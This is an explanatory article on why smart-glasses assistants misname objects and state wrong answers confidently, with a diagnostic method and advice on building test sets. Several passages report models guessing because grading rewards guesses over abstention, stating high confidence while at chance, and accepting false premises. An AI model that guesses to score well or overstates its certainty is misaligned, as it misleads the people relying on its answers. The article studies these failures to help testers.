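All of this describes models from 2023. Newer tests suggest that some of the errors arise after the encoder. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) tested 15 models on pictures of flowers, pets, food and other objects, with five names to choose from for each picture. One model, Molmo, chose correctly 68.4% of the time, while its own encoder, matched directly against the names, scored 86.7%. Evidently, the codes contained much of the information,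 but Molmo did not use it. The best model in the test, Qwen2-VL, still scored 4.6 points below its encoder. Fitting a better encoder raised scores by 4.5 points on these pictures but only 1.2 on general tests.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tried to separate the two stages by training a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the encoder's codes to find out what the codes contain. On a set of remote-sensing images, the probe on Qwen3-VL's codes was right 96.03% of the time, while the full model answered 71.34% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the codes clearly separated the categories.

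On ordinary photographs of aircraft, the order was reversed, with the probe scoring 55.65% and the model 92.29%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the weak point for these images. The comparison doesn't establish this very well, because the model picked from a short list of multiple-choice answers while the probe had to choose among all the aircraft types.

Encoders still have trouble with small details. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) traced some failures to the encoder, which divides a picture into squares and produces unstable codes for details no larger than one square. They also found that 29% of one leading model's correct answers to reasoning questions involved a mistake about what was in the picture, so a correct answer is weaker evidence of good vision than it seems.

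When the encoder is at fault, the model gets visible features wrong as well as the name. One way to check is with two sharp, close photographs, one of a plant with white bands on its leaves and one of a plant without them. If the model gives the same answer about the bands for both, the encoder has probably lost the difference. If it describes the bands correctly but still gives the wrong name, the fault is at a later stage.

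### Rare and closely related things are poorly learned

A model can reliably name an object only if its training linked that object to a name. The training data may include thousands of captioned photographs of a common garden bird but only a few of a rare beetle, captioned just "beetle". The model will then probably recognize the insect as a beetle but is unlikely to name the species.

Yu and colleagues used bird pictures to measure how a model called InternVL3 becomes less accurate as categories narrow. It answered 99.76% of multiple-choice questions correctly at the level of "bird or insect", 90.75% at "albatross or gull" and 61.18% at "black-footed albatross or Laysan albatross". On yes-or-no questions about species it scored 62.48%, where guessing would score 50%. Models still struggle with species, but broad categories are close to solved, at least in clear pictures. A current model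 would be unlikely to call a nearby duck a turtle.

The same researchers compared VLMs with the best specialised classifiers on five well-known collections. The VLMs had extra training on each collection.

| Pictures | VLM | Specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 95.25% | 98.60% |
| Cars | 90.55% | 97.10% |
| Birds | 85.60% | 93.10% |
| Dogs | 86.49% | 97.30% |
| Aircraft | 66.19% | 95.40% |

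Of the categories here, cars and aircraft are the most similar to products. The gap ranges from about 3 points for dishes of food to 29 points for aircraft. An assistant without that extra training would presumably trail by more.

*Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues, 2026) compared four small VLMs with BioCLIP, a specialist model trained on pictures of living things, at identifying wild animals from the same list of 96 species. On clear photographs, BioCLIP was right 89.7% of the time and the best VLM, Qwen3-VL 8B, 56.5%, though BioCLIP is less than a twentieth of its size. On pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, cropped to the animal, the scores were 71.0% and 32.0%. Part of the gap arose because the VLMs ran in a compressed form and sometimes gave no usable answer. The VLMs were also much smaller than the models that answer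 a wearer's questions from a server.

Larger models have trouble too. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures of birds from 3,442 species. Without a list of species to choose from, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the species correctly in 12.7% of the answerable pictures and GPT-5 in 10.4%. BioCLIP, which had a list, was right in only 17.0%. At the genus level, the three scored 52.8%, 45.6% and 57.0%, respectively. The test is far harder than naming the birds in a local park, because obscure species from all over the world count as much as sparrows. Both general models have since had successors, which may do better. Every model was more accurate when the choice was restricted to species that live near where the photograph was taken. Models also did worse on obscure objects in CRAG-MM, a test that uses pictures from smart glasses.

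Plant apps give some idea of how well a specialized tool can do. Pl@ntNet's worldwide model got the species right on the first attempt for 88.6% of single pictures in March 2026, according to *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API* (2026). It scored 86.4% on a Swiss collection and 72.1% on a worldwide collection from the nature site iNaturalist. An app like this is probably the safer choice for a wearer who mostly wants to identify plants, although these scores can't be compared directly with the bird scores.

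A model's overall quality is a poor guide to how precisely it can name objects. Ghosh and colleagues found two models that both averaged nearly 48% on general picture tests, but one scored 77.3% on fine-grained naming and the other 58.1%. A buyer therefore can't assume that the assistant with the better general score is also better at identifying mushrooms.

Too little training produces two patterns of error, and Zhou and colleagues found both. The models identified mule deer correctly only 3.1% of the time because they kept confusing them with a close relative. They identified aardvarks correctly 17.1% of the time, and their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. A tester who repeats a question may get the same lookalike each time or a series of different wrong names. The cherimoya, which got four wrong names, fits the scattered pattern. The small models also invented names,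 which is another clue to too little training. When they had no list, 5.9% to 9.6% of their answers were properly formed Latin names that belong to no species.

### Expectation overrides the picture

A model's training data contains many statements that chickens have two legs and very few pictures of chickens with three. Once the model has recognised a chicken, it is likely to answer "two" when asked how many legs it has, whatever the picture shows.

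In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or removing a chess piece. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right every time about the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.70% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. The accuracy average includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored about 51%, no better than guessing. Without those questions, the average would be about 11%.

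Some of these tasks are hard even for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time pressure. A probe of the models' encoders recovered the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy, so visual perception wasn't the models' main limit. Removing the background raised their average to 38.14%, presumably because the scene had helped trigger the expected answer.

Newer models still have this weakness. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one with an unusual number of ears, wheels or other parts. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. The best score on altered pictures was 64.6%, from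 the open model Gemma 4 31B. In about 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They made errors much more often when parts were missing than when parts were added.

The two sets of pictures differ too much for the rise from 17% to nearly 50% to show a year's progress. Both studies also measure counting rather than naming. They are relevant because altering a picture is one of the few ways to tell whether an answer came from the picture or from associations learned in training. The everyday equivalent is probably a familiar bottle with an unfamiliar word on it, such as the alcohol-free version of a well-known beer.

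The wearer's own question can supply the wrong expectation. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, took 258 photographs and paired an object in each with a lookalike that was absent. One photograph shows a man with a newspaper and no magazine. They put four kinds of question to ten models, and the average scores show how the error builds up:

| Question | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
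| Is a real object there? | "Is the newspaper in the image?" | 97.36% |
| Is an absent lookalike there? | "Is the magazine in the image?" | 77.78% |
| Where is an absent object that resembles nothing in view? | The same kind of question about a television | 72.76% |
| Where is an absent lookalike? | "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" | 43.51% |

Correct answers to the last two questions had to reject the premise. The best model, Qwen3.5-Plus, did so for 74.81% of the lookalikes, and the worst, Gemma 3 4B, for 1.94%. Qwen3.5-Plus had also chosen the pairs of objects, which may have given it an advantage. With a second automatic grader, the average was only slightly lower, at 42.44%.

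When Wang and colleagues tested five models with and without reasoning before the answer, reasoning lowered accuracy on the hardest question from 60.93% to 40.16%. One model wrote in its reasoning that the picture contained no licence plate, considered which nearby sign the user might have meant, and ended by placing the licence plate to the right of a street sign. In CounterCount, by contrast, reasoning raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points. This may be because the CounterCount questions were about how many parts there were and had no false premise, so the extra steps could go into counting, while the PVFH-Bench questions gave the models a false statement to build on.

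On the hardest question, more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors involved objects that the same model had correctly said were absent when asked directly. A wearer who picks up the molasses and asks "How much salt is in this soy sauce?" may therefore get a figure for soy sauce from a model that would have answered "What is this?" correctly. The clearest sign of this cause is an answer that changes with the wording of the question. Another sign is an answer that describes the usual version of an object when the picture clearly shows an unusual one.

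### The answer is about the wrong object

Identifying an object correctly doesn't help if it is the wrong object. Some systems decide which object "this" refers to before the language model starts. In GLIMPSE, a small program looks for hands that hold or point at something and for objects likely to carry text. It then selects the region with the highest confidence score and passes it to the text reader. If the user asks about a jar but a poster behind it gets the higher score, the model receives the poster's words.

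An assistant can also answer from outdated text. When GLIMPSE has no readable text from the moment of the question, perhaps because the frame was blurred, it uses the most recent text it has. This usually helps, but a wearer who has just turned from one package to the next could get an answer about the first. To guard against this, GLIMPSE requires a fresh reading when the wearer points at something.

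Neighbouring objects can affect the answer even when the question identifies its target precisely. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or marks followed a regular pattern, changed one cell and asked about that cell. The models were right 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers gave the number that fitted the surrounding pattern. A supermarket shelf with eleven jars of one jam and one jar of another is similar, although the study did not test that case. Wang and colleagues found a related mistake in PVFH-Bench, where models failed most often because they treated a real object, such as a newspaper, as evidence of an absent one.

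Image search can also return a lookalike, and the model then repeats its name. A typical system turns the picture into a code and looks in its index for the nearest codes. *Eyes Wide Shut?* shows that two plainly different pictures can have nearly the same code, and a search that relies on those codes would return one for the other. The search also returns its nearest match when the right product isn't in the index.

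When an assistant misidentifies an object, it typically gives a name that is correct for something else. If the name belongs to the previous item or one nearby on the shelf, the system probably picked the wrong target. If the wrong answer includes oddly exact details, such as a model number that appears nowhere in the picture, that suggests it came from a search result.

### Finding the cause of one wrong answer

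A tester who has saved the picture and the exact question can often narrow down the cause by trying five changes, each altering one thing from the original. The original and each changed version need ten attempts, as in the record of the molasses bottle. A rise from one correct answer in ten to nine is a clear improvement, but a rise from five to seven could easily be chance.

| Change | If the answer becomes right | If it stays wrong |
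|---|---|---|
| Crop the picture to the object | Shrinking, neighbouring objects or the background caused the error | The cause lies in the object's own image, the question, the search or the model |
| Retake the picture closer | The first picture had too little detail | Detail is probably not the problem |
| Reword the question neutrally | The wording suggested the wrong answer | The expectation, if there is one, comes from the picture |
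| Offer a list of candidate names | The model can match the name to the picture but doesn't produce it unaided | The encoder or the training is at fault |
| Switch retrieval off | The search returned a lookalike | The error arises without the search |

**Cropping** needs the original file and some room around the object. Zhou and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy on tightly cropped animals than on whole pictures (31.7% against 33.9%), perhaps because the crop removed useful surroundings. A crop can correct the answer by removing neighbouring objects or by letting the object keep more of its pixels when the system shrinks the picture. To find out which, the tester can paint the surroundings grey and leave the picture at its full size. If that also produces the right answer, the surroundings caused the error. If only the crop works, the object was too small. For glasses that don't accept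 saved pictures, the tester can use the maker's phone app instead, though it may use a different model.

A closer picture should show the same side of the object in the same light. Otherwise, a better angle or less glare may explain the improvement. If the model misidentifies the object in a crop of the original picture but names it correctly in a closer one, the original lacked the necessary detail, and sending a larger version of that file would not have helped.

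A neutral question, such as "What is this?" instead of "Is this soy sauce gluten-free?", doesn't name anything that the model should identify from the picture. Asking one can rule out the wording as the cause of a mistake, but not the model's expectations in general. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced words like "parrot" with "animal", accuracy hardly changed because the models recognised the parrot anyway. Telling the models that some pictures were altered and that they should count only what was there raised accuracy by only 4.3 points. A better check is to cover the familiar logo with a thumb and ask again, as long as the product name stays visible.

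The list of candidate names should contain the right name, a few lookalikes and "none of these", in a different order each time. A model that guesses among five options will be right one time in five, but three times in a row only one time in 125. The model should also get the list once without the right name. If it then picks a lookalike instead of "none of these", it may have been choosing the closest option in the earlier runs too. If the model misses the right name when it is on the list, asking about a visible feature in a new conversation that mentions no names helps to tell whether the cause is a weak image encoder or too little training on that object.

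**Retrieval** is the hardest to control from outside. Developers can disable it, but a wearer may only be able to say "answer without searching", and can't be sure that this works. If a public image search for the same picture shows the wrong name among the first results, the assistant's own search may have found it too. Sometimes a correct answer becomes wrong without the search, which means the search had been making up for gaps in the model's training.

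Suppose an assistant calls a haworthia an aloe in nine of ten attempts. Cropping out the other pots doesn't help, and neither does taking the picture from 20 cm away. The question was "What is this plant?", so the wording did not cause the error, which persists with search turned off. Given a list of five succulents, the assistant picks haworthia nine times out of ten, and when haworthia is missing from the list, it picks "none of these". So the picture is good enough, and the encoder separates the two plants. The assistant fails to produce the rarer name without a list to choose from, and doubling the camera's resolution would not fix that.

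## Why wrong answers sound certain

The assistant that called a haworthia an aloe in nine of ten attempts would have used the same words for a real aloe. Even if the model gave the two names nearly equal probabilities, the wearer couldn't tell from the reply that it was unsure. A model's internal probabilities, the confidence figure it gives when asked, and the tone of its ordinary reply often indicate different levels of certainty.

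### How a 40% guess becomes a flat statement

Suppose a walker looks at an orange mushroom and asks what it is. The model has generated "This is a" and now computes probabilities for what comes next. This invented example has only three candidates, each counted as a single piece of text.

| Next words | Probability | If the walker eats it |
|---|---|---|
| chanterelle | 40% | Good to eat |
| false chanterelle | 35% | Can upset the stomach |
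| jack-o'-lantern | 25% | Poisonous |

A system that always chooses the most likely wording replies, "This is a chanterelle." It would give the same reply if the probability were 99%. If the probabilities in the table are realistic, the reply is wrong six times in ten, and the mushroom is poisonous one time in four.

Other systems pick the next words at random, in proportion to their probabilities. Over 100 attempts, the walker would hear "chanterelle" about 40 times, "false chanterelle" 35 times and "jack-o'-lantern" 25 times, each without any hedge. This method is less accurate, because the chance of a right answer falls to 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or about 35%. The name may change if the walker asks again, as it did with the cherimoya, which is a clue that the answer is uncertain, but most people ask only once.

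A hedge such as "It might be" normally comes at the start of a sentence, so the model has to generate it before the object's name. Captions and field guides mostly come from people who knew what they were describing, so training text probably contains many more sentences that open without a hedge than with one.

Once an assistant has named an object, the rest of the sentence is easy to predict. In "This is a chanterelle, an edible mushroom with a scent of apricots", nearly every word is a safe continuation of the ones before it. If the name has a probability of 40% and the other eleven words average 95%, the whole sentence averages 90%. This high average reflects fluent English and hides the low probability of the name, the one word that matters. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem with yes-or-no questions about pictures, where the probability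 of the whole reply mixes confidence in the answer with fluency.

### Why training favours a guess

The best-known explanation of why models guess comes from three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models start guessing in pretraining, when they learn to imitate a huge body of text, and keep guessing because later tests reward it. In one example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

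In their argument about pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compare generating a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Generating is at least as hard, because any model that generates text can also be used to judge statements, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. They prove that the model's rate of generating false statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging an equal mix of true and false statements, minus two corrections. One correction is small when a question has many possible wrong answers, and the other is small when the model's probabilities are realistic.

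If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. A judge sorting right dates from wrong ones can do no better than a coin toss, and the proof puts the model's error rate at about twice the judge's 50%, so a model that answers will nearly always be wrong. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text is a good guide to how many are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true.

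A finished product could still avoid false answers by replying "I don't know" whenever the model lacks the answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, models seldom do this because of how developers grade them after pretraining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. On such a test, answering "chanterelle" with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.40 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher average score than declining.

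Guessing can raise a model's score substantially across a whole test. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of them right and scores 70, so it ranks higher despite its 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contained a false statement.

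They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the rule in the question. If the rule is to answer only when confidence is above a fraction *t*, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to the mushroom.

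| Required confidence | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for "chanterelle" at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.40 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.20 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.40 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.00 |

The paper lists the penalty for a required confidence of 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. Abstaining scores zero in every row, so it beats the guess once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches one point. Setting the required confidence means deciding how bad a wrong answer is, and even 90% seems low for wild mushrooms.

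### How far the incentive argument goes

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* objects on commercial grounds that people would not put up with a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. The 30% figure is unreliable because the article derives it from the paper's analysis of facts that are rare in training text, such as birthdays in obituaries, and people ask about those less often than about ordinary things. The worry is reasonable, though, since an owner who keeps hearing "I can't tell" may stop wearing the glasses. An assistant could also give its best guess with a warning, but the proposed scoring rule allows only an answer or an abstention.

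The mathematics also applies less well to pictures than to birthdays. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework behind this work defines truth only by the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper divides statements into valid ones and errors, and it allows pictures as input, but its leading examples are about text. A mushroom's gills and colour are evidence for its name, so the name isn't an arbitrary fact like a birthday. The 20% calculation therefore can't predict how often glasses misname plants. The argument about grading applies much better to pictures, because a picture test that gives no credit for "I can't tell" also rewards guessing.

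A harder problem for the theory is that some models guess far more than others. Public tests alone can't explain this, because the models' makers have all faced much the same ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* asks instead why models ever stop guessing. It argues that companies train models to guess less after pretraining until the rate seems acceptable, and then release them. On that view, the manufacturer largely chooses how often an assistant guesses.

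### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, asks models factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. To measure guessing, the firm reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rest are abstentions and partly correct answers.

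The rates below for the Gemini and Claude models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for GPT-6.2 come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Date | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 59% |
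| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 28 October 2026 | 4% |

A model with a guessing rate of 50% can be wrong on far fewer than half of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had that guessing rate and a net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures imply that about 65% of its answers were right, 17% were wrong and 17% were abstentions or partial answers. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 58% of questions, but by the same calculation it was wrong on only about 5%. Argon was right on 48% and wrong on 2%. A buyer who can look things up elsewhere might well prefer Argon to Opus, even though Opus was right more often.

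A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

The rate can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, on an earlier version of the test. It also varies with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4% at medium effort and 11% at high. Google's glasses will use Gemini, but that name covers many models. The latest, Gemini 4 Neon, was Google's fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

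Buyers should also check what a "hallucination rate" measures. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the rate as 4.2%, then as 2% later the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Artificial Analysis put the same model at about 50%, which is so much higher that it must come from a different measure.

All the questions in AA-Omniscience are text, so the rates indicate how readily a model guesses when it lacks a fact. They don't measure how often it misreads a picture. A model might decline a question about an obscure court case and still name every mushroom it is shown. At most, its text rate is a reason to test whether it guesses about images.

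### Asking the model how sure it is

A wearer who doubts an answer can ask, "How sure are you?" The model generates its reply in the same way as any other text, even though the reply sounds like a measurement. Two experiments from 2026 compared the confidence figures models gave with what was happening inside the model.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small VLMs on 100 food photographs, with four names to choose from for each. Both models received every photograph in 19 versions: the original, and three strengths each of blur, darkness, glare, tilt, compression and reduced detail. One of them, Qwen2-VL-2B, also had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

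| Picture | Right answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 87–90% |
| Strong blur | 93% | 87–90% |
| Moderate darkness | 92% | 87–90% |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 87% |

When Ferdous blurred the pictures, the model's stated confidence barely changed, but this was a small fault because its accuracy barely changed either. The mismatch was much greater with the darkest pictures, where the model chose the right answer from four options only 22% of the time. Guessing without the picture would give about 25%, so the photographs were not helping, yet the model's stated confidence was still 87%. Smart glasses may be similarly overconfident in a dim restaurant.

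The other model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a number. In a trial of three prompts with five attempts each, the best prompt produced a usable figure once. Otherwise the model returned only the names of dishes.

Ferdous also recorded the average probability that each model gave to the words of its answer, and checked how well this separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Under strong glare, Qwen2-VL scored 0.91 on its internal probabilities and 0.69 on its stated confidence. With reduced detail, the scores were 0.95 and 0.50. The internal probabilities evidently contained some information about the model's mistakes that the user never saw. In severe darkness, the internal score fell to 0.62, which is indistinguishable from chance on 100 pictures.

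The paper's title is stronger than these results justify. Qwen2-VL got only one of the original photographs wrong, so its internal score of 0.92 on them is based on a single error. Strong glare produced 13 errors, the most of any condition except severe darkness. Ferdous also notes that the near-constant figure of 90% may partly come from the example answers in the prompt. Internal probabilities are not always informative either. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an internal confidence of about 0.999 throughout a well-known set of everyday picture questions.

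If the model's stated confidence doesn't come from the picture, it may come from the model's reasoning about the picture. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using mathematical questions about images. They had a model, Qwen3-VL-4B, describe the image, reason about it, answer, and rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Then they swapped in a different description, left everything else unchanged, and asked for the rating again. The rating stayed practically the same in about 40% of cases, and in 58–72% of cases when they swapped the answer instead.

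They ran the same test on VL-Calibration-4B, a version of the model with extra training to make its stated confidence more accurate. It was even less sensitive, and its confidence ratings hardly changed in 82–90% of cases after a new description of the image.

Neither experiment removed the image entirely, but Yang and colleagues did hide the model's written reasoning, a quarter at a time, before it rated its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as more of the text was hidden, then rose when all of it was hidden. Confidence also did not reliably fall after the model wrote "wait" or "let me recheck". In one case, Qwen3-VL repeatedly expressed doubt, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

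These results also show that a good average can mislead. Calibration is the match between the confidence a system reports and how often it is right. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence score doesn't help identify the one answer in ten that is wrong.

All the models in these experiments are small, while the assistants on sale mostly rely on much larger ones. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) reports that it is contested whether stated confidence becomes more accurate with size. Ferdous cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues in which three large commercial models of an earlier generation, including GPT-4 Vision, stayed overconfident as pictures got worse. Calibration was better where the models refused more often. Training can also make the internal probabilities of large models less accurate. Kalai and colleagues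 reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice text questions, which show that its probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. A spoken "I'm 90% sure" deserves little weight until the manufacturer publishes a test of its assistant.

### One short spoken answer

Even if a model has good internal probabilities, they help the user only if the product conveys them. Visual search on a phone typically shows a page of captioned photographs that match the image. The walker could see chanterelles and jack-o'-lanterns side by side, compare the gills and notice that the results disagree. Glasses without a display replace that page with a single spoken sentence.

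Expressing doubt makes a spoken answer longer. At 150 words a minute, an assistant can say "This is a chanterelle" in under two seconds. It needs about ten to say "It could be a chanterelle, a false chanterelle or a jack-o'-lantern. I can't tell them apart from this picture, and the jack-o'-lantern is poisonous." Few people want ten seconds of caveats about every tin and signpost, so designers have good reason to keep replies short, but the longer answer is clearly justified for mushrooms and medicines.

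A friend who was unsure would probably slow down or trail off, but an assistant's speech software reads a 40% guess and a 99% certainty in the same tone. A listener also can't reread a sentence to catch the word "probably".

Showing matches on a lens display or on the phone would help, but it would not solve the problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments on chatbots in which access to sources could help people identify wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust even when they gave the answer little support. Similarly, a sharp photograph of a real chanterelle shown beside a wrong answer might lead people to trust that answer more.

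### What hedged wording does to trust

The easiest change would be to add "I think" or "it might be" to answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier work in which hedged language lowered trust, while confident language raised it even when the answer was wrong. The paper's list of confident markers includes "definitely" and "without doubt". Listeners may also take "This is a chanterelle" as certain, although it contains no such marker.

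Lowering people's trust in answers is useful only when those answers are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment that compared confident replies with hedged ones such as "I'm not sure ...". The hedged replies made people less confident and led them to accept fewer answers, but did not improve accuracy.

Hedging every answer can reduce the number of errors a wearer accepts without making the accepted answers more reliable. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges all 100, so the wearer ignores four in ten, right and wrong alike. The wearer accepts 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so one accepted answer in five is still wrong. If the assistant instead hedges only 25 answers, including 15 of the 20 errors, the 75 plain answers contain only five errors, and the wearer knows which answers to check. Selective hedging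 requires a usable internal signal of which answers are likely to be wrong, and a model whose stated confidence stays at 87% in the dark can't provide one through its wording.

Well-placed hedges may still not lead to better decisions. The same paper cites a study in which people rightly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but decided no better overall because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A walker who needs help recognising a chanterelle can't check a 40%-confidence identification by looking harder. The walker can still leave the mushroom alone, and a plain "don't eat it" is more useful for that decision than a percentage.

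People also judge an assistant by its record. Rechkemmer and Yin, whom the paper also cites, found that the accuracy people had observed affected their acceptance of answers more than the stated confidence did. Relying on the record is sensible when it is representative. But wearers can mostly check only the answers about things they already recognise, such as their own dog or a parked scooter, and the assistant is most likely to get those right. They may then trust it as much when it identifies a mushroom they don't recognise.

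## Building a test set that resembles everyday use

A test set is a collection of pictures and questions for which the tester already has the right answers. It measures an assistant's performance more fairly than a wearer's own experience does, but its scores are useful only if the questions resemble the ones people will ask.

Two published test sets illustrate most of the choices. *WearVQA* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,520 questions that a team at Meta put together about pictures from Ray-Ban Meta glasses. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes 31,173 questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken with their phones. A new test set should use pictures from smart glasses, as WearVQA does, and questions from people who need the answers, as VizWiz does.

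### Define the uses and sample real questions

The first step is to write down who will use the assistant and what for. A blind person sorting the post and a gardener looking up plants require different test pictures, and a wrong answer has different consequences for each of them.

Next, the tester needs to know what these people ask and how often, and a usage log is the best source. In the trial of *VisionClaw* (2026), an experimental agent for smart glasses, 39% of 555 spoken requests used the camera. Judging by the published averages, the trial had only about four participants, so the figure is a rough guide at best. *Say It My Way* (2026) reports a diary study of blind users in which about 40% of interactions included a request for a description, 20% a request to read text, 10% a question about where something was and 9% a question about what something was. In VizWiz, by contrast, "What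 is this?" is the most common question.

The questions should also be worded the way real users ask them. VizWiz questions are spoken, and some recordings start late, which leaves fragments such as "oven set to thanks?" WearVQA's questions are much tidier because paid annotators wrote them and were told that each must have a single short answer that someone could work out from the picture and common sense.

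*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a benchmark built from online communities' questions. Filtering kept between 0.2% and 14.4% of them, depending on the platform. The remaining questions are easier to grade, but they no longer represent what people ask. A tester can instead keep a vague question and decide in advance what a good reply would be, such as asking which object the wearer means.

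The tester then sorts the questions into types. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) separates identification ("What kind of keyboard is it?") from verification ("Is there orange juice?"). The two types belong in separate groups because a question that names an object can suggest a wrong answer, as PVFH-Bench showed.

A random sample may contain too few questions of the rarer types. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) avoided this by sorting 2,500 random VizWiz questions into four types and drawing 150 from each. WearVQA's developers also set the number of questions per type for statistical reasons. About 60% of its questions require reasoning, such as counting or arithmetic, and only 23% just require recognising an object or text. Both samples distort the everyday mix of questions, so their overall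 scores need reweighting to match it.

Privacy rules keep some of the most important questions out of these test sets. Gurari and colleagues removed pictures showing prescriptions, financial statements and addressed mail. WearVQA's collectors could not record in medical facilities or keep pictures containing medical information. So neither set helps much in testing whether an assistant misreads a prescription label. A tester can use staged objects instead, such as a mock letter or an empty medicine box with an invented patient's name.

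### Take the pictures with the device itself

Results on clean pictures from the web can be a very poor guide to how a model will do in everyday use. In *GlassGround*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models 3,250 tasks that involved finding a button or other element on a phone screen. The models were right 94.8% of the time on screenshots and 48.5% on pictures of the same screens from head-worn cameras. Qwen3.8-27B ranked last on the screenshots but first on the camera pictures, while Muse Glimmer-30B fell from second place to last.

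Software can't fully imitate this effect. Shrinking the screenshots to the size they had in the camera pictures lowered accuracy only to 85.4%. Adding the camera's perspective and the real background lowered it to 77.7%, still 29 points above the result for real pictures. The advice to use the actual camera also applies to naming objects with Ray-Ban glasses, but the size of the drop may differ, because the study tested locating things with research glasses and headsets.

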